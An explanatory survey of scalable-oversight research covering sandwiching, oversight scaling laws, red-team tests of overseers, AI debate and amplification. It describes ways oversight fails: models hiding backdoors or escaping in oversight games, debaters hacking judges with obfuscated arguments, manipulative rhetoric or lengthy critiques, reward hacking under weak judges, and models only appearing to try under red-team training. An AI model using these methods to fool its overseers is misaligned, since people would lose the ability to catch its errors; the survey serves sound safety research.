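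Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) followed in October with *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which used 416 raters and 3,957 questions chosen for their relevance to safety. They took a vote among three raters as the human answer, compared it with answers from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and tested 260 combinations of dataset, model, assistance and measure of confidence.

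| Study | People alone | AI alone | Always choosing the right answer if either had it | Choosing by the tested rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | about 78% | 69.3% at best |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% (Sonnet) | 78.0% | on average 0.3 points worse than the better of the two |

Both studies found considerable room for improvement, but neither found a reliable way to achieve it. The possible improvement depends partly on the choice of questions. Shi and colleagues deliberately picked datasets on which AI models often failed, so the 78% doesn't show how much people would add to ordinary work. Their data is still a good argument for keeping people involved, because human mistakes overlapped less with each model's mistakes than the two models' mistakes did with each other. This made a person a more useful second opinion than another AI.

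That advantage shrank when the AI helped the raters. Some raters saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short explanation. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. On questions it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. The results were similar with Gemini's help, which split each question into parts. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the entire drop. The pattern is still worrying for oversight, because the raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors while their overall accuracy hardly changed.

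Other kinds of help may work better. Xu and colleagues recount that Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved complementarity in fact-checking in 2025, although just showing people the model's output often didn't help. Raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. The later studies, which Jain also led, covered many more kinds of task but mostly showed people the model's own answers, so they don't contradict the earlier result. That result fits with how people used quotations to check answers about a story.

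### What happens as the gap grows

An oversight method that works when the AI system is slightly more capable than the overseer may fail when the difference is large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having language models play games in which one acts as the overseer and another tries to defeat oversight. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

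$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers users prefer. Engels and colleagues plotted skill at each game against general ability. They expected skill to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise with ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game.

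They also studied a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Four steps that each succeed 80% of the time give 41%, which is still better than a single large step that succeeds 20% of the time. These are their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game:

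| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

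How quickly each side improves may matter more than these percentages. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, although this was because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters did not become harder to judge. That would be very useful, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout. Stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

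The percentages come from lines fitted to the results of simple games between models that researchers had told to misbehave. A system that had learned to deceive people during training might act differently. The calculation also treats the links in a chain as independent, but related models may share blind spots. Still, measuring how success changes with the gap in ability between overseer and system is more informative than a single test, because a method that works well today can fail as the gap widens.

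### Novices and experts are all human

Sandwiching measures a gap between two groups of people, but the main worry is a gap between all people and an AI system. The experts' answers define success, so the test counts an error as correct if the experts make it too. In a sandwiching experiment in nineteenth-century physics, for example, an overseer who doubted the luminiferous aether would have scored lower, because physicists at the time believed in it.

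The model has also learned from what experts wrote. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions like theirs are common on the web, so their model already had some training for the task. On a question that no human has answered, the model has no expert answer to repeat, and its mistakes may be different in kind.

Sandwiching is too pessimistic in some ways. Unlike a novice in a law or surgery experiment, a specialist overseeing a superhuman system in their own field would know the basic facts, recognise standard tricks and have years of practice at checking arguments. Shi and colleagues say their experiments can't establish how people and superhuman systems would complement each other.

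Sandwiching needs experts who outperform the model, and on many tasks experts no longer do. Researchers can use a weaker model instead, but then they aren't testing oversight of the model they plan to release.

### Getting the answer from somewhere else

The person who grades the test doesn't have to be cleverer than the model if they have information that the model and the overseer lack. Researchers could take a scientific problem whose solution hasn't been published yet, ask the model to solve it, and have people who don't know the answer judge the model's solution. They could do the same with forecasts by giving the model and the overseer only what people knew at an earlier date. In both cases, they have to make sure the answer wasn't in the model's training data and the model can't find it online.

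These tests are closer to real research than exam questions are, but they still use problems that people managed to solve or events that people could observe. Mathematics allows a harder test, because software can check whether a proof is correct. Researchers could ask mathematicians to judge correct and faulty proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, without telling them the software's results. This would measure how well people judge proofs that experts cannot check themselves, though success with proofs might not carry over to other fields.

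Another approach is to attack the oversight method on purpose. A *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, trains a copy of the model to get bad work past the overseer. If the worry is that the model could hide security flaws in code, the test might go like this:

1. The red team chooses a harmful effect that anyone can verify afterwards, such as deleting a particular file from a server the model has no permission to use.
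2. It trains the copy to write code that has this effect and still wins the overseer's approval.
3. Researchers run the approved code in an isolated environment and count how often the file disappears.
4. If it disappears, they strengthen the oversight method and the red team tries again.

This lets researchers attack the oversight of the model they want to use, on the tasks they want it to do, so they don't have to extrapolate from weak models to strong ones. The test works even if the overseer doesn't understand the code, because the missing file proves that an attack got through. But the test is useful only if deleting the file is about as hard as causing the damage people are worried about. Deliberate attacks may also differ from honest mistakes, as Wen and colleagues' probe experiment suggests.

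If the overseer catches all of a red team's 300 independent attempts, researchers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind, but a different kind of attack might succeed every time. The result is worthless if the model that the red team trains to attack the overseer can resist that training and only appears to be trying.

Red teams can find failures on questions that nobody can answer. They can train two copies of the model, each to win the overseer's approval for one of two contradictory answers. If the overseer approves both in separate sessions, at least one approval must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. However, an overseer who passes this test could still be wrong every time, by always favouring the same false answer.

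The test becomes more complicated when the overseer relies on AI assistants, because the assistants might help the model get bad work approved. The red team then has to attack the whole arrangement by training the assistants as well as the model. The researchers who proposed this kind of testing found a counterexample to every formal version they devised. They thought the counterexamples were fairly unrealistic and that common sense might be enough to decide whether a red team had succeeded.

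## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Red teams attack an oversight method to test it. Debate makes the attack part of training by rewarding one AI system for showing the judge what is wrong with another's answer.

### How the game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic version:

1. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, see a question.
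2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of each place's merits, but if both debaters always choose the strongest reply available, a single line of argument can replace all the others. Similarly, a beginner watching two Go masters cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

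The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is a debater's best strategy, and developers can skip the debate after training and use the system's first answer. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a simple, fast computer program to show how far debate could extend a judge's reach in principle. Alone, such a program can solve only problems that have a quick solution method. With one AI system proposing answers, it can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as a very large sudoku. With two systems that debate perfectly, it can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it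 takes. One of them is finding the best first move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A computer could try every possible game one at a time without using much memory, but it would need an enormous amount of time.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. In their one small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the agents could only choose which pixels to reveal and couldn't lie about them.

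### Finding one wrong step among 1,024

Suppose Alice reports a company's bank balance after 1,024 transactions, and Bob thinks the figure is wrong. The judge has time to check one transaction.

Alice first has to state the balance after 512 transactions. If Bob accepts that figure, the mistake must be in the second half, and if he disputes it, there must be a mistake in the first. Alice then gives the balance in the middle of the disputed half, and they repeat the process. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds only one transaction is left. Alice and Bob agree on the balance before it and disagree on the balance after it. The judge then needs to do only one sum to find out who was wrong. Every extra round doubles the length of argument the judge can handle, so twenty rounds would cover more than a million transactions.

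Disputes about software can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The two trace the disagreement to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is installed. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

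The judge has to get that last step right. In each round, the judge also has to check that the parts add up to the whole and hold both debaters to what they said earlier. Everything else can be beyond the judge's understanding.

### When the judge has a blind spot

Now suppose the judge handles 99% of the transactions correctly but always adds refunds that should be subtracted. The judge would be right 99% of the time on transactions picked at random, but the debaters choose which transaction the judge checks.

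A dishonest Alice can add one refund instead of subtracting it, just as the judge would. An honest Bob traces the disagreement to that refund, because it is Alice's only error, and the judge rules for Alice. A dishonest Bob can exploit the same weakness against an honest Alice by accepting every figure before a refund and disputing every figure after it. The judge then checks the refund, gets it wrong and rules for Bob.

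The verdict is therefore only as reliable as the judge's least reliable assessment of any step a debater can bring up. The honest side would still win 99% of debates if the judge's mistakes were random, but it could lose every debate involving one kind of step if the same number of mistakes were concentrated there. Training rewards debaters for finding such weaknesses, a behaviour researchers call *judge hacking*.

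An honest debater may be able to correct the judge's mistake or make an argument that avoids it. Bob could explain to the judge that refunds reduce the balance, or Alice could make the case from a bank statement instead. Debate should help with mistakes that people recognise once somebody points them out. It can't help if the judge keeps making the mistake after hearing the best available explanation and no argument avoids it, which may happen well outside the comprehensible region.

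Irving has since acknowledged that systematic human bias can break the scheme before the debate protocol has any effect, although some protocols might withstand some kinds of bias. He was particularly concerned about using scalable oversight for AI safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats good human input as a separate requirement. It also requires some guarantee that training explores enough strategies, and a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments. Even if researchers meet these conditions, the safety case would apply only to low-stakes uses, where no single mistake does great harm, which excludes the decisions in which a critical failure of judgement would matter most.

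### Flaws that neither side can find

A debate can also fail even when the judge would get every step right. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates, mostly about physics problems, in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers found ways to counter many of them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument the debate had moved on to.

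Researchers found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know the conclusion of such an argument is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, but neither can find it.

Suppose the question is whether an enormous number is prime. It isn't, and a quick test shows this, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far more computing power than either debater has. Alice argues that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it, so it must be prime. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so he has to guess. Alice splits the range he picks, and he guesses again. If only one of 1,024 small ranges contains a factor that would expose Alice, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it after ten rounds. If he misses it, the judge checks a range that contains no factor and sees nothing wrong with Alice's argument.

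Bob can give a valid proof that the test works. But Alice can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere, which is what Bob says about her argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who can't find a flaw in it, and a step that is correct when checked.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this factoring trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor means little. But they built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. To make one, a dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a relevant claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, and builds on it. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. The debater can then support the answer with several false claims without knowing which ones are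 false.

An honest expert may be right to feel 90% sure of something because of long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their attempt can be as long and fragile as a dishonest argument. In some of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure of individual steps to reach the right verdict, which is probably unrealistic.

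They concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater can then win with limited computing power. But for a large program, somebody would have to explain in full why every part works, which removes much of debate's appeal.

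In *prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed Bob's task. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
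4. Alice splits that claim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what remains.

Alice earns points when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next, or differ from the final human verdict, provided Alice named the right direction. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small starting reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with Alice's answer.

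Suppose Alice splits the search for factors into four ranges, one of which contains a factor. Neither debater knows which one, so Bob gives each claim that a range has no factors a 75% chance of being true. Those estimates are right on average, so Alice can't expect to gain by calling any of them too high or too low. She therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that she can't find either. If Alice's claims are all true and Bob deliberately gives them low probabilities, she can challenge the one he underestimated most and gain points.

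Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find good enough probabilities without using much more computing power than Alice. But an honest Alice can win only if she can answer every claim that might come up and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the claims can't produce a large doubt about the conclusion. Specifically, if each claim's probability of being wrong is at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion's must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed number.

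The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies found to work, with the conclusion that most studies support it. Here $\rho$ is 4, so if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the studies' errors are linked.

The bank balance is much less stable because every transaction has to be right. Each time Alice splits the list in half, the doubt about the whole can be twice the doubt about each half, so $\rho$ is 2. The proof guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least

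$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where $d$ is the number of times Alice splits the argument. With ten splits, that is 1/2,048. Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough for such a small reward to make a difference, and the cost of computing them grows with the square of the accuracy, which here is more than four million. The guarantee therefore saves nothing compared with checking all 1,024 transactions. It helps with arguments in which many claims support the conclusion and few are indispensable.

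Alice may also lose with a correct but unstable argument, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. This is a sensible way to fail, since it rejects some correct answers instead of approving false ones. But the proof assumes that the human verdict in the last round is correct, so it offers no protection against a judge with a blind spot.

The first version of the theory defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who later joined the project corrected the error. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post announcing the protocol, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. An early attempt to train language models with the protocol failed, apparently because the way such models learn doesn't match the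 theorem's assumptions.

### When the judge can't see the text

In most of the encouraging experiments, the debaters could read a short story that was hidden from the judge, who had to answer multiple-choice questions about it. In 2022, debates of only one or two turns did not help people answer such questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results with longer debates between people. The debaters could read a story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy with a single adviser. Debates between AI models (GPT-4) didn't show the same benefit.

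A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between AI models helped judges answer questions correctly. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if lies are harder to defend than the truth.

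These judges lacked information, but they could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. A debater who found the decisive sentence could quote it, and the judge would understand it. The judges were therefore closer to an overseer who has no time to read a long report than to one who could read every page of a proof and still not follow it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge and on tasks, such as mathematics and coding, where nothing was hidden. Debate generally beat consultancy. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the text was hidden, but the results were mixed when nothing was hidden. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate between untrained debaters helped only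 when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When the judge starts with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people, which hid no text from the judges. The study recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for such aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

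| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B (a small open model), after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The vote gave more weight to people who felt more confident. The changes in the table for consultancy and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

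The results for people are encouraging, because a false belief is harder to fix than a missing fact, but they are modest. Guessing would have scored 50%, so about half of the gain after a debate only brought the judges back to that level. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the nine-point difference between scores after debate and after consultancy could easily be chance. A quarter of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong.

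The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already, which left debate little to add. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to benefit, and Gemma too weak to follow them. But this explanation is tentative, because the gap was presumably largest for the human judges, and they did benefit.

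Several judges with different blind spots might protect against judge hacking. The voting result supports this for people, although discussing the question before a final answer added nothing. For AI judges, using different models mattered more than using more judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Identical judges share their mistakes and can talk one another out of correct answers, so a panel of them can do more harm than good.

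### Training the debaters

In all these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. Using debate to train them is a harder test, because they can gradually learn which misleading arguments persuade the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the trained model wrote a critique of the solution before the judge decided. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

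Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. The two-point gain is small, but keeping it through further training is valuable because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop.

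This worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials, the judge favoured long critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words solved this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

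The word limit countered a weakness that the researchers had noticed because they had the right answers and could see the critic defeating correct solutions. On a question with no answer key, a critic might always win because the criticisms are right.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can check. This gives them less reason to mislead the judge, but it depends on them cooperating in good faith, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

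### How well rhetoric works on human judges

The critic's long critiques fooled an AI judge, and people have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The debaters had the story and the judges didn't. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style:

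- It kept returning to information the judge had seen early on (anchoring).
- It used fallacies, such as a false choice between two options.
- It used impressive jargon.
- It argued at greater length.

The manipulative side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four styles had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of participants could identify the manipulative side, and 48% of them chose it, compared with 63% of the others.

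Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The difference may come from the stories, since there were only four and each kept the same speaking order throughout. If it comes from the speaking order, it could be a serious problem for debate.

The size of the main effect is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI models, which may have made the effect larger. But they also told the debaters which tricks to use, and a system trained on thousands of verdicts could find better ones and adapt them to a particular judge. The experiment shows that an opponent's chance to reply doesn't cancel out the effect of ordinary rhetoric, but it can't show what a far more capable debater could do.

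### Whether it is safe to read the debate

The AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth objects that letting a person read a debate between superintelligent systems is itself unsafe. The judge rewards the winning system only after reading the arguments, so if a system can write something that overwhelms a person's judgement, the harm may happen before the verdict. Wyeth would rather limit how capable AI advisors are and what they may say.

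Debate can protect a judge from manipulation that a warning can undo, because a debater loses if the judge falls for its opponent's trick and so has a strong incentive to expose it. This protection fails if the judge can no longer take in the warning, much as a single malformed message can crash a computer before its security software responds.

The rules could let a debater ask the judge to stop reading the other side's arguments, but they would then have to determine who wins. If the debater who asks for the stop wins 25% of the time, a system that attacks the judge wins 75% of the time even when its opponent stops it, so it has an incentive to attack. Raising the figure to 75% makes attacking less attractive, but a debater who is losing an honest debate can then ask for a stop and probably win. No figure removes both the incentive to attack the judge and the incentive to stop an honest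 debate.

A better reply is that the judge doesn't have to read the debate. In the bank balance example, software could run all ten rounds and show the judge only the last transaction and two numbers. Prover-estimator debate also needs human judgement only in the final round. Irving and colleagues expected most debates to be judged by a model trained to predict human verdicts, so people would read only a few. Each of these measures gives the debaters fewer chances to manipulate a human judge, though using a predictive model brings back the weaknesses of AI judges.

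People would still have to read the answer, as with any system. The greater difficulty is that many important questions can't be reduced to two numbers. In a debate about whether to release a new AI system, the last step might be a paragraph interpreting a set of safety tests. Kenton and colleagues found that strict word limits can prevent a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. A longer limit would give honest and manipulative debaters alike more room to make their case.

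## Amplification: splitting hard questions into ones people can judge

In amplification, a person splits a question into parts, AI helpers answer all of them, and the person combines the answers. In a debate, by contrast, two sides compete, and the judge follows only the part of the argument they dispute. Amplification depends on the person choosing the right sub-questions, the helpers giving sound answers, and the person combining those answers soundly.

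### How iterated amplification works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. An expert's overall impression may be far from the best judgement possible, and evidence about how a finished system performs arrives ten years late. But a person can ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, then split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

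Iterated amplification turns this into a training method:

1. A person receives a question and writes a sub-question that would help them answer it.
2. A copy of the AI model answers the sub-question. The person asks a few more, then answers the original question.
3. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, so the person doesn't have to take part every time.
4. The main model learns to give, in one go, the answer that the whole team would have given.
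5. The improved model becomes the helper, and the process repeats.

A person $H$ and a model $X$ working as a team are written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. The model begins by answering at random, so the person works almost alone and the model learns to copy their simplest answers. Once the model can handle simple questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too. If the person always asks five sub-questions, three levels of splitting produce 125 small questions. The trained model is supposed to approximate the answer of that whole team, though it may reach it in a completely different way.

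The helpers don't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to imitate. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations do better than one person despite office politics, which copies of a model trained only to answer the question shouldn't have.

The team has no outside standard for a good answer, so the model learns what counts as good from how the person combines the parts. This includes value judgements, such as how much disruption to accept for a cheaper railway. If the person consistently underestimates one kind of risk, the model will learn to underestimate it at every level.

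Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A model trained this way learned to solve them almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

However, a hand-written program played the part of the person, and it automatically received the right answers to the simplest questions, such as whether two points are connected. The experiment showed that the training loop can work, but it didn't test whether people can split up real questions or what happens when they misjudge the simplest ones.

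The step in which the model learns from the team can also fail on its own. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses separately whether each proposal trains for the right objective and whether the trained model would pursue it. Better sub-questions help mainly with getting the objective right.

### Recursive reward modelling

In *recursive reward modelling*, the AI helpers assist a person in evaluating a piece of work rather than producing it. The person's ratings then train the next system through reinforcement learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, DeepMind's 2018 agenda, describes this as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

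Its example is an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so AI helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers by rating their work. The scheme relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce at every level.

A system that imitates a team can't be expected to do much better than the team, but one trained on the team's ratings can produce work the team would never have thought of, as long as the team recognises it as good. It can also learn to exploit whatever the team fails to check. If no helper looks for plagiarism, for example, training may reward a novel copied from an obscure book.

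The list of things to check therefore has to be complete. The DeepMind agenda suggests having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions. This should catch anything people recognise as important once they see it. But people also train the second agent, so it may not learn to raise an issue whose importance they don't understand.

As the chain of helpers grows, the person does less of the evaluation and relies more on systems they evaluated earlier. The agenda leaves open whether small mistakes in one system cause larger ones in the next. If the mistakes stay within bounds, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, by showing that each step preserves the safety established in the step before.

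### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 125 yes-or-no sub-questions, all of which have to be right, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that everything is right is

$$0.99^{125} \approx 0.28$$

Now suppose three helpers answer each sub-question independently and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least two helpers are, which has a probability of

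$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The chance of getting all 125 right rises to about 96%. That is an impressive return for tripling the work, but it depends on the helpers making different mistakes. If some sub-questions fool every helper, asking more of them doesn't help:

| Share of the 1% error that all helpers have in common | All 125 right, one helper each | All 125 right, majority of three |
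|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 96% |
| Half | 28% | 53% |
| All | 28% | 28% |

Even different models can share many blind spots. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, where zero means the errors are unrelated and one means they always coincide.

Splitting a task finely can work extremely well when the errors are independent enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. The system also discarded answers whose structure suggested a mistake, especially one that several copies of the model might make together. This is a real achievement, because at a 1% error rate, a majority vote of three would still have left about 300 wrong moves in a million. But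 simple rules determine the right move in this puzzle, and most questions that need human judgement have no rules that settle each step.

Checking only some of the steps creates another problem. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano imagines asking a model whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, a person asks the same question about each half of the range and makes sure the answers are consistent. They then pick one half at random and repeat the process until they reach a single number, which they check by hand.

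If the model wrongly believes that 1 is prime but makes no other mistake, its answers are all consistent with one another, but the total is wrong. The random path reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts, so the person will almost certainly approve the answer. In a debate, an opponent who knew about the mistake could point the judge to it. Christiano concluded that a checking system has to direct attention to where a surprise is most likely, though that requires some idea of where to look.

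### Inputs that break the person

Christiano distinguishes random lapses from inputs that reliably cause a person to fail. *Reliability amplification* means reducing the harm from random lapses. If three people each have an independent one in a thousand chance of behaving badly, the chance that at least two of them do so is about three in a million.

A simple vote often isn't enough, because a question like "What should we do next?" can have many good answers, and three sensible people may propose three different plans. Christiano therefore suggests that the members discuss their proposals and vote for every one they approve of. Suppose each member picks a plan at random from 99 good ones and one bad one. If they can't recognise one another's good plans, the vote won't reduce the failure rate below 1%. The vote can also fail if a badly behaved member is much cleverer than the others.

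*Security amplification* is meant to deal with what Christiano calls attacks, messages that reliably make a person stop cooperating honestly. A clever argument might persuade someone to sabotage the group, and it would also persuade ten copies of that person. The aim is to arrange the work so that nobody sees the whole argument.

*Universality and security amplification* describes a group in which one person might have to answer "When did this event happen?" without knowing whether the larger question is about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. This would give someone trying to manipulate the group less control over what any member reads.

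Christiano gives a rough mathematical version. Let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability of arriving at question $Q$ by a random process that, half the time, picks a larger question and then one of its sub-questions. The complexity of $Q$ is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

so rarer questions count as more complex. If every question has 16 sub-questions, a sub-question is simpler than the original as long as nobody who sees it could guess the original with a probability above 1 in 32. The hope is that people can keep splitting questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano doubted that this definition of complexity was the right one, but thought a better one could be found.

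He also suggested testing how simple an attack could be. A person who wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people about two million. He thought a team that also did some deliberate searching for dangerous questions could test the equivalent of 100 million random ones. He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure about everything in between. The method is useful only if a set small enough to be safe is still rich enough to build good answers from.

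Splitting a question into small pieces helps less when the person's own intuition is wrong. "Is it wrong to delete an identical copy of a conscious being?" is a short question, but almost anyone may answer it unreliably. Christiano proposes asking many variants of such a question and treating each reaction as one piece of evidence. This helps if a particular wording misleads people, but not if they make the same mistake under every wording.

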